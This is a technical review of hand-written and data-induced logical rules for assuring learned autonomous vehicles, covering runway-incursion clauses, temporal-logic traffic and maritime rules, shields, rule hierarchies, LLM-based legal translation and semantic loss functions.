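# Hand-written rules and rules learned from data in the assurance of learned autonomous systems

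## The two sources of rules and what assurance asks of them

Autonomous cars, ships and aircraft increasingly rely on models fitted to data, such as neural networks, instead of programs written by engineers. Before such a vehicle goes into service, an assurance engineer has to give grounds for believing that it is acceptably safe. Explicit rules help because a person can read them and a program can check them. Engineers can write rules by hand, putting law, standards or expertise into formal notation, or induce them with a program that generalises from examples such as incident reports and recorded trajectories. The main technique for inducing rules is inductive logic programming (ILP), which searches for if-then rules that fit a set of examples.

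### A runway crossing as sentence, predicates and clause

In 2023 an aircraft at New York's JFK airport crossed the wrong runway and caused a near miss. At Tokyo's Haneda airport, two aircraft collided on the runway. Wang, Patrikar and Scherer (2026), in *World2Rules*, cite both events to show why airport ground traffic needs explicit rules. A one-sentence rule covers a common form of the hazard: if one aircraft is landing on a runway while another is crossing it, the two may collide.

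A computer can check the sentence once someone has broken it into predicates. A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of given objects. Here the conditions need two, `landing_runway(aircraft, runway)` and `cross_runway(aircraft, runway)`. The hazard needs one more, `collision(aircraft, aircraft)`, which Wang and colleagues use for any potential collision or loss of separation, so it can be true of two aircraft that never touch. Together they make a clause:

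```
collision(V0,V1) :- landing_runway(V1,V2), cross_runway(V0,V2).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The part before the sign is the head, and the part after it is the body. V0 stands for the crossing aircraft, V1 for the landing aircraft and V2 for the runway. Because V2 appears in both conditions, the clause applies only when both aircraft are using the same runway. An ILP program produced the clause, but a controller who knew the notation could have written the same one, and nobody could tell from reading it whether it was learned or written by hand.

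### Why testing a learned planner leaves a gap

A planner is the part of a vehicle's software that chooses its path. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (Manas and Paschke, 2025) distinguishes planning from trajectory prediction, which forecasts where other road users will go. A learned planner chooses paths using a model fitted to data. In imitation learning, a training program adjusts a network until its paths resemble those of human drivers. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes rewarded actions more likely.

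Even a long series of test runs without a failure gives limited evidence about how often such a planner fails. Suppose the planner fails with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 3,000 runs without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in a thousand. This bound applies only to conditions like those of the test runs, and Manas and Paschke point out that learned methods can perform poorly outside the conditions of their training data. Many planners also contain random elements, such as sampling from a probability distribution, so they may produce different plans for the same scene.

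The system may also change after the test. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents built on large language models. Developers keep updating the model, tools and prompts of these agents, and even well-tested agents fail in new ways once in use.

A rule partly closes this gap because it has variables. The runway clause covers every pair of aircraft and every runway, including combinations that nobody has tested. But relying on the rule means someone must make sure its predicates are right.

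### From sensor readings to alarms

Grounding is the step that turns sensor readings or text into true or false predicates. A surveillance system might turn two radar tracks into `landing_runway(a1, r1)` and `cross_runway(a2, r1)`, from which the clause yields `collision(a2, a1)`. If the tracker places a2 on a taxiway by mistake, the clause yields nothing. This failure is easy to overlook in logic programs. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) explains that ILP usually adopts the closed-world assumption, under which anything not stated to be true counts as false. A missed detection therefore gives the same result as a clear runway. One remedy is to assign probabilities to predicates. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), a neural network reads an image and outputs the probability of each safety-relevant fact.

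Background knowledge is the set of facts and definitions that a rule learner receives before it sees any examples. Some of these facts need no sensor, such as `intersecting_runways(r1, r2)`, which comes from the airport map.

The runway clause describes a single moment. Rules about behaviour over time need temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One such rule is "always, if another aircraft is landing, hold short of the runway until that aircraft has vacated it".

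Engineers can apply the same rule softly or hard. A soft rule makes violations less likely but still possible, as when training deducts reward each time a simulated aircraft crosses in front of a landing one. If the rule is hard and its predicates are correct, a mechanism enforces it on every output, such as a component that cancels any taxi command that would cause such a crossing.

A rule's precision is the share of its alarms that are right, and its recall is the share of real hazards it detects. In a test with 44 runway incursions and 44 harmless cases, the rules that Wang and colleagues induced caught 39 incursions and raised no false alarms, giving a recall of 88.6% and a precision of 100%. A rule with poor precision would halt traffic unnecessarily, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

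### Where a rule comes from and where it acts

An engineer who has a rule must still decide how it will affect the vehicle. That decision is separate from where the rule came from, but the literature often conflates the two because much of it considers only one origin. Magnini (2026), in *Symbolic Knowledge Injection & Extraction for Autonomous Learning*, defines injection as making a model's predictions follow from, or agree with, "some given symbolic knowledge", and requires the user to provide that knowledge. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) goes further and defines prior knowledge as coming from a source independent of the data. Read literally, this definition excludes every rule that a program induced from recordings. The taxonomy in *Informed Machine Learning* (2019) is more useful here because it separates the source of the knowledge, its notation and its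 place in the learning process.

Rules can act on a learned system in five places.

**During training**, a rule shapes what the network learns. Manas and Paschke survey reinforcement learners whose reward includes penalties for traffic violations. For rules learned from data, the example has to come from video games. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system that builds an automaton, a small diagram of states and transitions, from a learner's own exploration, then uses it to guide further training.

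In **blending**, a rule-based component and a learned one share the decision. In *RuleFuser* (2024), a learned planner and a rule-based planner rate the same candidate paths, and the less familiar the scene is, the more weight the rule-based rating gets. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns temporal-logic rules from recorded human driving and uses them to pick one of 15 candidate paths.

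Rules in the **output layer** are part of the computation that produces the output. Probabilistic logic shields work on the network's action probabilities, using hand-written safety clauses to calculate the probability that each action is safe. The closest example with learned rules is NeSyFOLD, an image classifier that Delvecchio and colleagues discuss, in which ILP derives the classification rules from features a network detects.

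An **action filter** checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces those that fail. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents an algorithm that builds such a filter, called a shield, from temporal-logic rules. The shield works without access to the learner's internals. *AgentSpec* (2025) applies the same idea to traffic law for automated vehicles. Ma and colleagues start with expert rules for software and household agents, then use ILP to generate suggested revisions from recordings that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

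An **offline monitor** is a program that checks recordings or simulations without affecting the vehicle's behaviour. Examples include formal verification against traffic regulations written in temporal logic and the test of the runway clauses.

| Attachment | Effect on the output | Hand-written rule | Induced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Soft | Penalties for traffic violations (Manas and Paschke) | Automaton from a game-player's traces (Delvecchio and colleagues) |
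| Blending | Soft | Rule-based planner weighted by unfamiliarity (*RuleFuser*) | Scoring rules from human driving (Xiong and colleagues) |
| Output layer | Soft or hard, by design | Safety clauses over action probabilities (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*) | Image-classification rules (Delvecchio and colleagues) |
| Action filter | Hard, given correct predicates | Traffic-law rules (*AgentSpec*) | Expert rules revised by ILP (Ma and colleagues) |
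| Offline monitor | None; raises an alarm | Traffic regulations in temporal logic (Manas and Paschke) | Runway clauses (Wang and colleagues) |

Most of these cells have little published work on induced rules. Xiong and colleagues report that they were the first to explore learning readable rules directly from driving data. The action-filter example is of mixed origin and does not protect a vehicle, and the output-layer example classifies images. An engineer who wants to put an induced rule into the output layer or action filter of a car or an aircraft therefore has few examples to follow.

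A single system can also combine hand-written and learned parts. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), a person supplies the safety specification while a program learns the model of the environment from recorded traces, and the shield needs both. Experts chose all 13 predicates used in the runway clauses. The driving rules in *FLoRA* likewise combine predicates that people designed, though the program also learned the thresholds inside them. In practice, "induced" means that a program found how to combine predicates that people had chosen.

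### How the two lines of work developed

The thin cells have a historical explanation: learning rules and enforcing them grew up in different communities.

Work on learning logical rules goes back to the 1960s and 1970s, and Cropper and Dumančić credit Stephen Muggleton with founding inductive logic programming (ILP) as a field in 1991, at the intersection of machine learning and knowledge representation. In an early application to drug design, Ross King and colleagues in 1992 gave an ILP system called Golem background knowledge about chemical structure and pairs of compounds, stating for instance that drug 20 was more active than drug 15. Golem returned readable rules about which substitutions make a drug more active. ILP suited this problem because chemists wanted rules they could criticise and had few examples, and ILP can sometimes generalise from a single example.

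*Follow the STARs* (2025) traces shielding, a way of enforcing rules, to the runtime monitoring of computer programs and the supervision of feedback controllers in engineering. Both start from a specification that someone has already written. When researchers later applied shields to reinforcement learners, a person still wrote the specification.

Neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logic, brought the communities closer without merging them. Delvecchio and colleagues still divide the field into rule mining and rule enforcement, with program synthesis as a further branch. The literature review behind Magnini's thesis found 117 works on adding symbolic knowledge to learned models and 132 on extracting it from them. Researchers have since extended ILP from molecules to behaviour. *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025) uses an ILP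 system to search for the shortest rules that explain the recorded decisions of a planner acting under uncertainty.

### Enforcement, generalisation and auditability

An assurance engineer can put any cell of the grid to three tests.

The test of enforcement is whether the vehicle's behaviour obeys the rule. That depends mostly on how the rule is attached to the system. It hardly matters whether the rule was written by hand or learned from data, since a filter blocks an action the same way in either case.

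A rule generalises if it still separates safe from unsafe under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training, such as a new airport, fog or an unfamiliar type of vehicle. Both the rule's origin and its grounding matter a great deal to how well it generalises.

Auditability is how easily a person can read a rule, trace it to a statute or a set of examples, and work out its consequences. Logical notation helps but does not guarantee it. One person could review the runway system's 15 rules over 13 predicates in an afternoon. The full rule set in *FLoRA* has 124 rules over 83 predicates. Each rule is readable alone, but their joint effect is much harder to see.

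A rule can pass one test and fail another. For example, a reward penalty for running red lights is easy to read but weakly enforced. An action filter can apply a rule learned from data to every command, but the rule can still be wrong at a different airport. Evidence on each test belongs in the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### What counts against each source

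Wang and colleagues call writing safety rules by hand "incomplete and error-prone", and others explain why. Rules depend on one another, and it is hard to set thresholds such as the minimum acceptable time to a possible collision. Some hazards arise only from combinations of actions. In an example from Ma and colleagues, an agent reads a password file and then calls an outside service. Each step is routine, but the sequence may be theft. Hand-written rules also stay fixed while the system around them changes. A shield requires more work because it needs a model of which actions are unsafe in which states. According to *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), engineers often write that model at design time and then treat it as complete.

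Learning from data avoids some of this. The comfort limit for forward acceleration that *FLoRA* learned from driving records, 1.1, was close to the 1.23 from a user study, and nobody had to tune it. But the data have defects too. Accidents are rare, reports are noisy, and driving records show almost only acceptable driving. When Xiong and colleagues trained without terms that penalise permissive rules, every rule the program returned was trivial, meaning that any driving would satisfy it.

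Rules learned from data also pick up drivers' habits. One learned rule amounts to saying that a plan that exceeds the speed limit must include overtaking. Xiong and colleagues present this as a nuance that hand-written rules tend to miss. Many traffic codes don't allow speeding to overtake, so an assurance engineer would have to treat the rule as a record of what drivers do. The rule is also unstable, because its content depended on the mix of recordings. In types of scene where overtaking was rare, the program sometimes learned a plain speed limit instead.

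The notation used for rules also limits what a program can learn. In an experiment in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains* (2022), a stack of containers counted as safe if two rubidium containers touched or two water containers did. The rule language had no "or". Given eight safe examples and four or eight unsafe ones, the program found no rule that fitted them all. Given only safe examples, it did return rules, but some were uninformative, and there was no way to detect this from the data.

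Few direct comparisons of the two sources are available, and their results conflict. In simulated driving, the learned rules in *FLoRA* scored 0.92 against 0.90 for expert rules when other vehicles replayed recorded paths, and 0.93 against 0.91 when they reacted. The margin is small, and the score combines safety with progress and comfort. On the runway test, a hand-written rule set classified every case correctly, while the learned set missed five incursions. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the hand-written set to check that their 13 predicates could express the test scenarios, not to compete with the learned set. Its result shows that correct rules for those cases could be written with the predicates, but not that an expert who had not seen the cases would have written them.

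## Writing legal and safety rules as formulas

Turning a law or standard into a formula by hand takes seven steps: choosing the legal text, defining the predicates, setting the numerical parameters, writing the formula, adding exceptions, ranking the rule against others it may conflict with, and testing it on recorded traffic. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, took German motorway law through most of these steps. Its rule on following distance is short enough to work through in full.

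### The legal text, the predicates and the numbers

Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations (StVO) requires a driver to stay far enough back to stop behind the vehicle ahead, even if it brakes suddenly. The same section restricts when the vehicle in front may brake, so Maierhofer and colleagues split it into two rules. They also used the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers, because the wording of the regulations is too loose to apply directly. The regulations are worded loosely so that courts can judge cases in which evidence is missing. An autonomous vehicle records the traffic around it and can follow a more exact rule. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore restate each rule in precise ordinary language before writing any logic, so that lawyers can compare it with the law.

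The following-distance rule needs four predicates. `in_same_lane` is true when two vehicles share at least one lane, so a car straddling a line counts as in both. `in_front_of` is true when the rear of the other vehicle is ahead of the follower's front bumper. `cut_in` is true while another vehicle is moving into the follower's lane. The fourth, `keeps_safe_distance`, contains the vague part of the law. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) first codified the rules with phrases like "maintaining safe distance" left abstract. They then replaced each phrase with a concrete definition and verified the replacement in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

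Braking physics gives a definition of safe distance. Suppose the follower drives at speed v_f and reacts after a time t_r, and both vehicles then brake at the same rate b. The follower travels v_f·t_r + v_f²/(2b) before stopping, and the leader travels v_l²/(2b). The follower stops in time if the gap at the start is at least

```
d_safe = v_f·t_r + (v_f² − v_l²) / (2b)
```

The law does not specify t_r or b, so the engineer has to choose them. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², two cars both travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) need a gap of 15 metres, and doubling the reaction time doubles that gap.

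The formula then reads: always, if another vehicle is in the same lane and in front, the gap is at least d_safe. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) compared earlier attempts and found several versions of the safe-distance rule, most of them plain inequalities like this one. Rules about overtaking or giving way had received much less attention, and nobody had assembled a comprehensive set.

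### How much margin a vehicle keeps

Maierhofer and colleagues used metric temporal logic, which attaches time limits to operators such as "always" and returns true or false. Signal temporal logic (STL) works directly on measured quantities such as the gap in metres. It can therefore also return a robustness value, the margin by which a vehicle meets or breaks a rule. A program computes this value from the parts of the formula:

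- A comparison such as "gap ≥ d_safe" has the value gap − d_safe.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smallest value among its parts, and "or" takes the largest.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over all time steps, and "eventually" takes the largest.

"If A then B" means "not A, or B". A condition that is simply true or false, such as being in the same lane, has the value plus infinity when true and minus infinity when false. If A is such a condition, the rule takes the value of B when A is true. When A is false, the rule's value is plus infinity, so it does not affect the minimum. The version of STL in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) also has "until" and "since", each with a time window.

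Suppose a slower car cuts in at second 0 and the automated car behind it brakes. The numbers below are invented, and the reaction time and braking rate are the same as before.

| Second | Follower (m/s) | Leader (m/s) | Gap (m) | d_safe (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 26 | 25 | 29.00 | −4.00 |
| 1 | 28 | 26 | 22 | 20.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 26 | 26 | 21 | 13.00 | 8.00 |
| 3 | 26 | 24 | 20 | 19.25 | 0.75 |
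| 4 | 24 | 24 | 19 | 12.00 | 7.00 |

The robustness is the smallest margin, −4 metres, so the automated car broke the rule. Yet the other driver caused the violation. Maierhofer and colleagues provide for this with an exception that gives the follower a recovery time t_c after a cut-in begins:

```
always( in_same_lane and in_front_of
        and not (a cut-in began within the last t_c seconds)
        implies gap ≥ d_safe )
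```

If t_c is 1 second, the exception covers seconds 0 and 1. The smallest remaining margin is 0.75 metres, at second 3, so the car narrowly complied.

That verdict depends heavily on the parameters. Raising the reaction time from 0.5 to 0.6 seconds increases the required gap at second 3 to 21.85 metres. The robustness falls to −1.85 metres, so the same driving becomes a violation. Setting t_c to 4 seconds makes the exception cover the whole trace, so the car complies however it drives.

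Robustness also reflects only the worst moment, so a violation lasting one second can score the same as one lasting a minute. If a formula combines metres with metres per second, the engineer has to rescale them first, because the minimum would otherwise compare numbers in different units.

### Ranking rules that conflict

Engineers can resolve some conflicts between rules by writing an exception into one of them. The second rule that Maierhofer and colleagues took from section 4(1) forbids abrupt braking without reason, which could conflict with the duty to restore a safe gap, so they made an exception for when the car is too close to the one ahead. This becomes laborious as the rule set grows, because even seven rules form 21 pairs that might conflict.

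A rule hierarchy replaces many of these exceptions with one ranking. *RuleFuser* uses seven rules for city driving, each written in STL, in decreasing order of importance:

1. Avoid collisions.
2. Stay within the drivable area.
3. Obey traffic lights.
4. Keep to the speed limit.
5. Make progress.
6. Stay near the planned route.
7. Stay aligned with the planned route.

When a car cannot satisfy all seven rules, it may break a lower-ranked rule to satisfy a higher-ranked one. Suppose a truck is drifting into the car's lane, and the car can either stay at the speed limit and be hit or briefly exceed the limit and get clear. Both options satisfy the other rules. Under the hierarchy, the car should speed up because avoiding collisions ranks above obeying the speed limit.

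*RuleFuser* converts the ranking into a single reward for each path. A simple way is to give the rules weights of 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 and add up the weights of those a path satisfies. Each weight exceeds the sum of all the weights below it, so no combination of lower rules can outweigh a higher one. The path that ends in a collision scores 63, and the path that breaks the speed limit scores 119.

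Strict ranking can also produce results its designers may not want. Because staying in the drivable area ranks above obeying traffic lights, a car forced to choose would run a red light rather than drive onto the verge. The top rule, avoiding collisions, also depends on *RuleFuser*'s prediction that other road users will keep their current velocity, so a car could exceed the speed limit to avoid a collision that would never have happened. A reviewer can find the first problem by reading the list of rules, but finding the second requires knowing how the system evaluates its collision predicate.

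### Testing formulas on ship traffic

The final step is to run the formulas on recorded traffic, as Maierhofer and colleagues did with more than 2,500 vehicles. If a recorded driver violates a formula, either the driver broke the law or the formula is wrong, and someone has to examine the recording to find out which.

In *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules*, Krasowski and Althoff applied the method to ships. Of the 38 rules in the 1972 Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS), they formalised those on avoiding collisions between power-driven vessels, assuming open sea, deep water and good visibility. To their knowledge, nobody had expressed the regulations in temporal logic before.

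Two of the six formulas require a safe distance and a safe speed at all times. Three cover encounters in which a vessel must give way: crossing paths, meeting head-on and overtaking. The sixth requires a "stand-on" vessel, one that has priority, to keep its course until the encounter is over.

Larger predicates are built from smaller ones. The predicate `crossing`, for example, is true when a collision is possible, the other vessel is in the sector to the right, and that vessel is heading towards the left. `collision_possible` uses a velocity obstacle, a geometric construction. A program enlarges the other vessel to a circle that allows for the size of both hulls, draws a cone from its own vessel to the edges of that circle, and shifts the cone by the other vessel's velocity. The predicate is true if the program's own vessel has a velocity inside the shifted cone and the time to collision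 is short enough. The construction assumes that both vessels hold their course and speed, which is reasonable in open water.

In the crossing formula, a situation must begin and then last through a reaction time of 60 seconds. The vessel that has to give way must then have turned to starboard (right) by at least 20 degrees within 120 seconds of the start, and the crossing situation must end within 180 seconds. Most of these numbers are parameters that users can change:

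| Parameter | Value used |
|---|---|
| Half-width of the sector that counts as "ahead" | 5° |
| Smallest turn that other vessels can be expected to notice | 20° |
| Largest change of heading that still counts as keeping course | 10° |
| Time to react; time to manoeuvre | 60 s each |
| Time to collision below which the encounter rules apply | 420 s |
| Time to collision below which the distance is unsafe | 300 s |
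| Highest safe speed | 20 m/s |

The regulations fix the 67.5-degree limit that separates overtaking from crossing, but they do not specify the width of the sector ahead in which an encounter counts as head-on. Researchers usually set its half-width to 5 or 10 degrees, and the choice has legal consequences. If a vessel approaches from 7 degrees to the left, a half-width of 10 degrees makes the encounter head-on, and both vessels must turn. A half-width of 5 degrees makes it a crossing, and the vessel with the other on its left must hold its course.

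For the test, Krasowski and Althoff used radio position reports from January 2019 in three US coastal areas: 364 vessels off Florida, 447 off the middle of the East Coast and 487 off the upper West Coast. They selected moving vessels whose tracks came within about 2,000 metres of each other inside a ten-minute period, and interpolated the positions to one every ten seconds. The scenarios contained two to four vessels and lasted 10 to 106 minutes. Vessels complied with each rule in 98% to 100% of cases, and on average 98% complied with all six.

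These results suggest that the formulas do not classify ordinary navigation as illegal, but they are weaker evidence that the formulas would detect dangerous navigation. A vessel that never enters a crossing situation satisfies the crossing formula automatically, just as the car with the four-second recovery time satisfied the distance rule. The speed formula accepts anything from zero to 20 m/s, a typical engine limit, although the convention makes safe speed depend on visibility and traffic density. A stronger test would include recordings in which experts had already identified violations.

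The parameters are also specific to open water. With the 420-second threshold, two vessels crossing at right angles at 15 knots come under the crossing rule when they are about 4,500 metres apart. Krasowski and Althoff note that this may be too cautious near the shore.

### Gaps and conflicts in the marine rules

Some marine duties are hard to formalise even with adjustable parameters. Krasowski and Althoff left out the last-minute manoeuvre, which applies when the other vessel breaks the rules, because the convention specifies it too loosely. The rules also focus on pairs of ships, so a vessel may have to hold its course for a ship that is overtaking it and, at the same time, give way to another that is crossing its path.

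Vain, Tsiopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint Programming-Based Verification of COLREG Safety*, searched for such corner cases systematically. In constraint logic programming, the user states conditions on unknown quantities, and a solver looks for values that meet them all. The unknowns can be the ships' positions and movements. If the conditions require that every ship obeys the rules and that the outcome is still bad, any solution is a corner case. They found that ships in symmetrical positions that all decide in the same way can end up with impossible paths or pass dangerously close.

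For example, three identical ships may converge on one point from equally spaced directions. Each must give way to the ship on its right and hold its course for the ship on its left. If all three stop, none can proceed, which is a deadlock. If all three make the same turn, the symmetry remains and the problem can repeat, which is a livelock. Human crews could break the symmetry by radio or by one officer deciding to wait, but identical programs will not unless someone has written a rule for it. Such encounters are uncommon, so the problem would rarely appear in recorded traffic.

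*Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, by Verma, Varghese and colleagues, addresses conflicts between the duties of maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). The convention has no general ranking of its rules, so they derived one from its text, court judgments and the legal principle that a specific rule overrides a general one. Immediate danger comes first, followed by vessels with special status, such as those fishing or unable to manoeuvre. Restricted visibility comes next, then narrow channels and traffic lanes, and finally the ordinary rules for overtaking, head-on and crossing encounters. Some of the ranking depends on fine distinctions. For example, the UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that the crossing rule still applies to a ship approaching a narrow channel until it is on its final approach. Verma and colleagues wrote the ranking as logical clauses, partly so that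 an ILP system could use them as background knowledge.

In one of the three scenarios Verma and colleagues worked through, a cargo ship must give way to a tanker on its right, but there is shallow water to the right and a fishing vessel with higher priority to the left. They conclude that the ship should slow down substantially and turn only slightly. Under Krasowski and Althoff's crossing formula, this sensible response would be a violation unless the turn reached 20 degrees. Krasowski and Althoff assume deep water, which excludes this case, so anyone who reuses the formula near a shoal has to add the missing exception.

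The scenario also shows how hard it is to formalise "good seamanship", the convention's appeal to the judgement of a competent sailor. The printed clauses establish that the duty to the fishing vessel outranks the duty to the tanker, but none of them defines good seamanship or derives the decision to slow down. Verma and colleagues make that decision in their written analysis. They also wrote the ranking and the scenarios, so agreement between the two is limited evidence that the ranking is right.

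Lawyers could dispute the ranking too. In another scenario, a large ship confined by its draught to a narrow channel meets a ferry crossing from its right. The crossing rule would make the ship give way, but Verma and colleagues rank the ship's special status higher and require the ferry to give way instead. The convention only requires other vessels to avoid impeding such a ship, and Rule 8(f) adds that the ship must still comply with the steering and sailing rules once there is a risk of collision. On that reading, the ship would still have to give way. An explicit ranking at least lets a maritime lawyer find and challenge the disputed step.

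### Translating traffic law with language models

Formalising rules takes so much expert time that several groups have tried to automate it with large language models. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reviews an early system, TR2MTL, which translates German and international traffic rules into metric temporal logic. With GPT-4 and instructions to reason step by step, it was 72.91% accurate.

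*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on a harder set of 20 rules, which German courts had derived from the ban on crossing a solid white line. The model had to translate them into Prolog, a programming language made of clauses like the runway rule. With every method, it received a list of 60 existing predicates. It got 12 rules right when it translated them directly after seeing 19 worked examples, and 11 when it started from versions already rewritten in a restricted form of English. The new method gave no worked examples, but instructed the model to identify who may or may not do what, describe the traffic scene including unstated facts, write the clauses and explain them. This produced 15 correct translations.

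The improvement is uncertain because the sample is small. The four-stage method correctly translated four rules that direct translation got wrong, but got one wrong that direct translation had right. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

When translating directly, the model mistakenly wrote "and" instead of "or" for a lane where traffic could go straight ahead or turn left. No method captured the rule that drivers must not start to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. Each left out the connection between the narrow lane and the ban. The model turned duties such as "stop until the light turns green" into permanent prohibitions, partly because Prolog has no built-in temporal operators. It also often failed to establish which of two conflicting rules had priority.

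For safe following distance, the model produced a predicate such as `safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle)` without defining "safe". This completes the second step of the procedure but not the third. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may make fewer logical mistakes. But the legal text contains no reaction time or braking rate, so even a better model would need someone to supply these values, or data from which to estimate them.

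Translations can also be inconsistent. Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *You Take the High Road, and I'll Take the Low Road*, used Llama 3.3 70B to translate the junction rules of the UK Highway Code into Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program can convert to Prolog. With general instructions, the output varied slightly between attempts. They made it more consistent by adding a worked example and prescribing each step. A later correction phase checks for missing sentence patterns. Readers without training in logic can check Logical English more easily than Prolog, which helps when the reviewer is a lawyer.

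A correctly translated rule is of little use if the vehicle applies it in the wrong situation. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to assign each one the relevant tags from a set of 227 scenarios. Without further training, the model found 95.6% of the correct tags (recall), but only 19.3% of the tags it assigned were correct (precision). It often added "intersection" to provisions that only mentioned traffic lights. A standard fine-tuning method raised precision to 87.3% but cut recall to 39.0%. Jian and colleagues instead trained a short prompt for each tag, which gave 95.3% recall and 76.3% precision.

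The remaining errors matter because the system retrieves a provision only when the scene has all of that provision's tags. An unnecessary tag on a provision can therefore stop the system from retrieving it in scenes where the legal duty applies, while a missing tag makes the duty apply too widely.

Jian and colleagues also had the model state what a vehicle must and must not do in 896 combinations of road features. They compared its answers with human-written requirements, scoring word overlap from 0 to 1. Their method scored 0.73 for obligations and 0.77 for prohibitions, while the untrained model scored 0.23 and 0.15. Word overlap is a lenient measure for law, since "give way to traffic from the left" shares almost every word with "give way to traffic from the right".

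They then used the derived requirements to monitor 20 automated vehicles in a national competition. The monitor found that 85% of the vehicles crossed lane markings illegally and that more than half failed to give way when they should have. Experts checked and confirmed the monitor's results. Confirming the reported violations establishes the monitor's precision, but measuring its recall would also require searching the recordings for violations it missed.

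## Training a network towards the rules, or blending it with a rule-based planner

A formula that has passed its tests on recorded traffic affects a vehicle only after an engineer attaches it to the planner. The soft ways to do this are to penalize violations during training and to blend the network with a rule-based planner. Both allow violations, so the engineer has to find out how often they happen and in which conditions.

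### A penalty for breaking the red-light rule

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. To train towards a rule, a developer adds a term that grows as the outputs conflict with it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derived such a term for rules that combine true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". The network outputs a probability for each statement. The semantic loss treats the statements as independent, adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that satisfy the rule, and takes the negative logarithm:

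```
L(rule, p) = −ln Σ  Π p_i  ·  Π (1 − p_i)
             │   │            └ statements false in the combination
             │   └ statements true in the combination
             └ all combinations that satisfy the rule
```

Take the rule "if the light is red, stop", and suppose the network outputs P(red) = 0.9 and P(stop) = 0.7.

| Light | Car | Probability | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Stops | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | Satisfied |
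| Red | Drives on | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | Broken |
| Not red | Stops | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | Satisfied |
| Not red | Drives on | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | Satisfied |

The probabilities of the three combinations that satisfy the rule add up to 0.73, so the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus w times this loss, where the developer chooses the weight w.

If training raises P(stop) to 0.8, the probability of a violation falls to 0.18 and the loss to 0.20. Leaving P(stop) at 0.7 and lowering P(red) to 0.6 gives the same reduction. The rule's loss alone therefore cannot show whether the car has become more careful or worse at recognising red lights.

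The semantic loss depends only on a rule's meaning, so two logically equivalent formulas always get the same loss. Computing it can take a long time, because it sums over the combinations of true and false values that satisfy the rule, and twenty statements have more than a million possible combinations. Automated reasoning shortens the sum for some rules, but the computation remains long for many others.

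Xu and colleagues tested the loss on image classification, using the rule that exactly one class is correct. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, adding the rule raised a simple network's accuracy from 78.46% to 98.38%. With all the labels, accuracy hardly changed, from 99.34% to 99.36%. The rule made up for missing labels, which is encouraging for rare hazards. But these tests measured accuracy in classifying digits, so they don't show how often a trained planner would break a traffic rule.

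### Losses from fuzzy and temporal logic

Fuzzy logic avoids the long sum by giving every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replacing each logical operator with simple arithmetic. The choice of arithmetic changes the result. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) compares several versions of "if a then c". For the red-light example, 1 − a + ac gives 0.73, the same as before, while the smaller of 1 and 1 − a + c gives 0.8, and the larger of 1 − a and c gives 0.7. Rewording a rule can also change the result, even when the meaning stays the same. Under the first version, "if the light is red and the light is red, stop" scores about 0.76.

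Rules about measured quantities need a different treatment. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) sets out DL2, a logic in which "a ≤ b" has a penalty of zero when true and a − b when false. A car that needs a gap of 29 metres and has 25 would incur a penalty of 4. Temporal-logic losses extend this to whole trajectories, for instance by penalising a negative robustness value. A robustness penalty corrects only the worst moment of a trajectory unless the developer replaces the minimum in the robustness formula with a smooth approximation. Manas and Paschke describe trajectory predictors with temporal-logic penalties. They also describe diffusion models that apply temporal-logic rules while generating a path by gradually removing noise.

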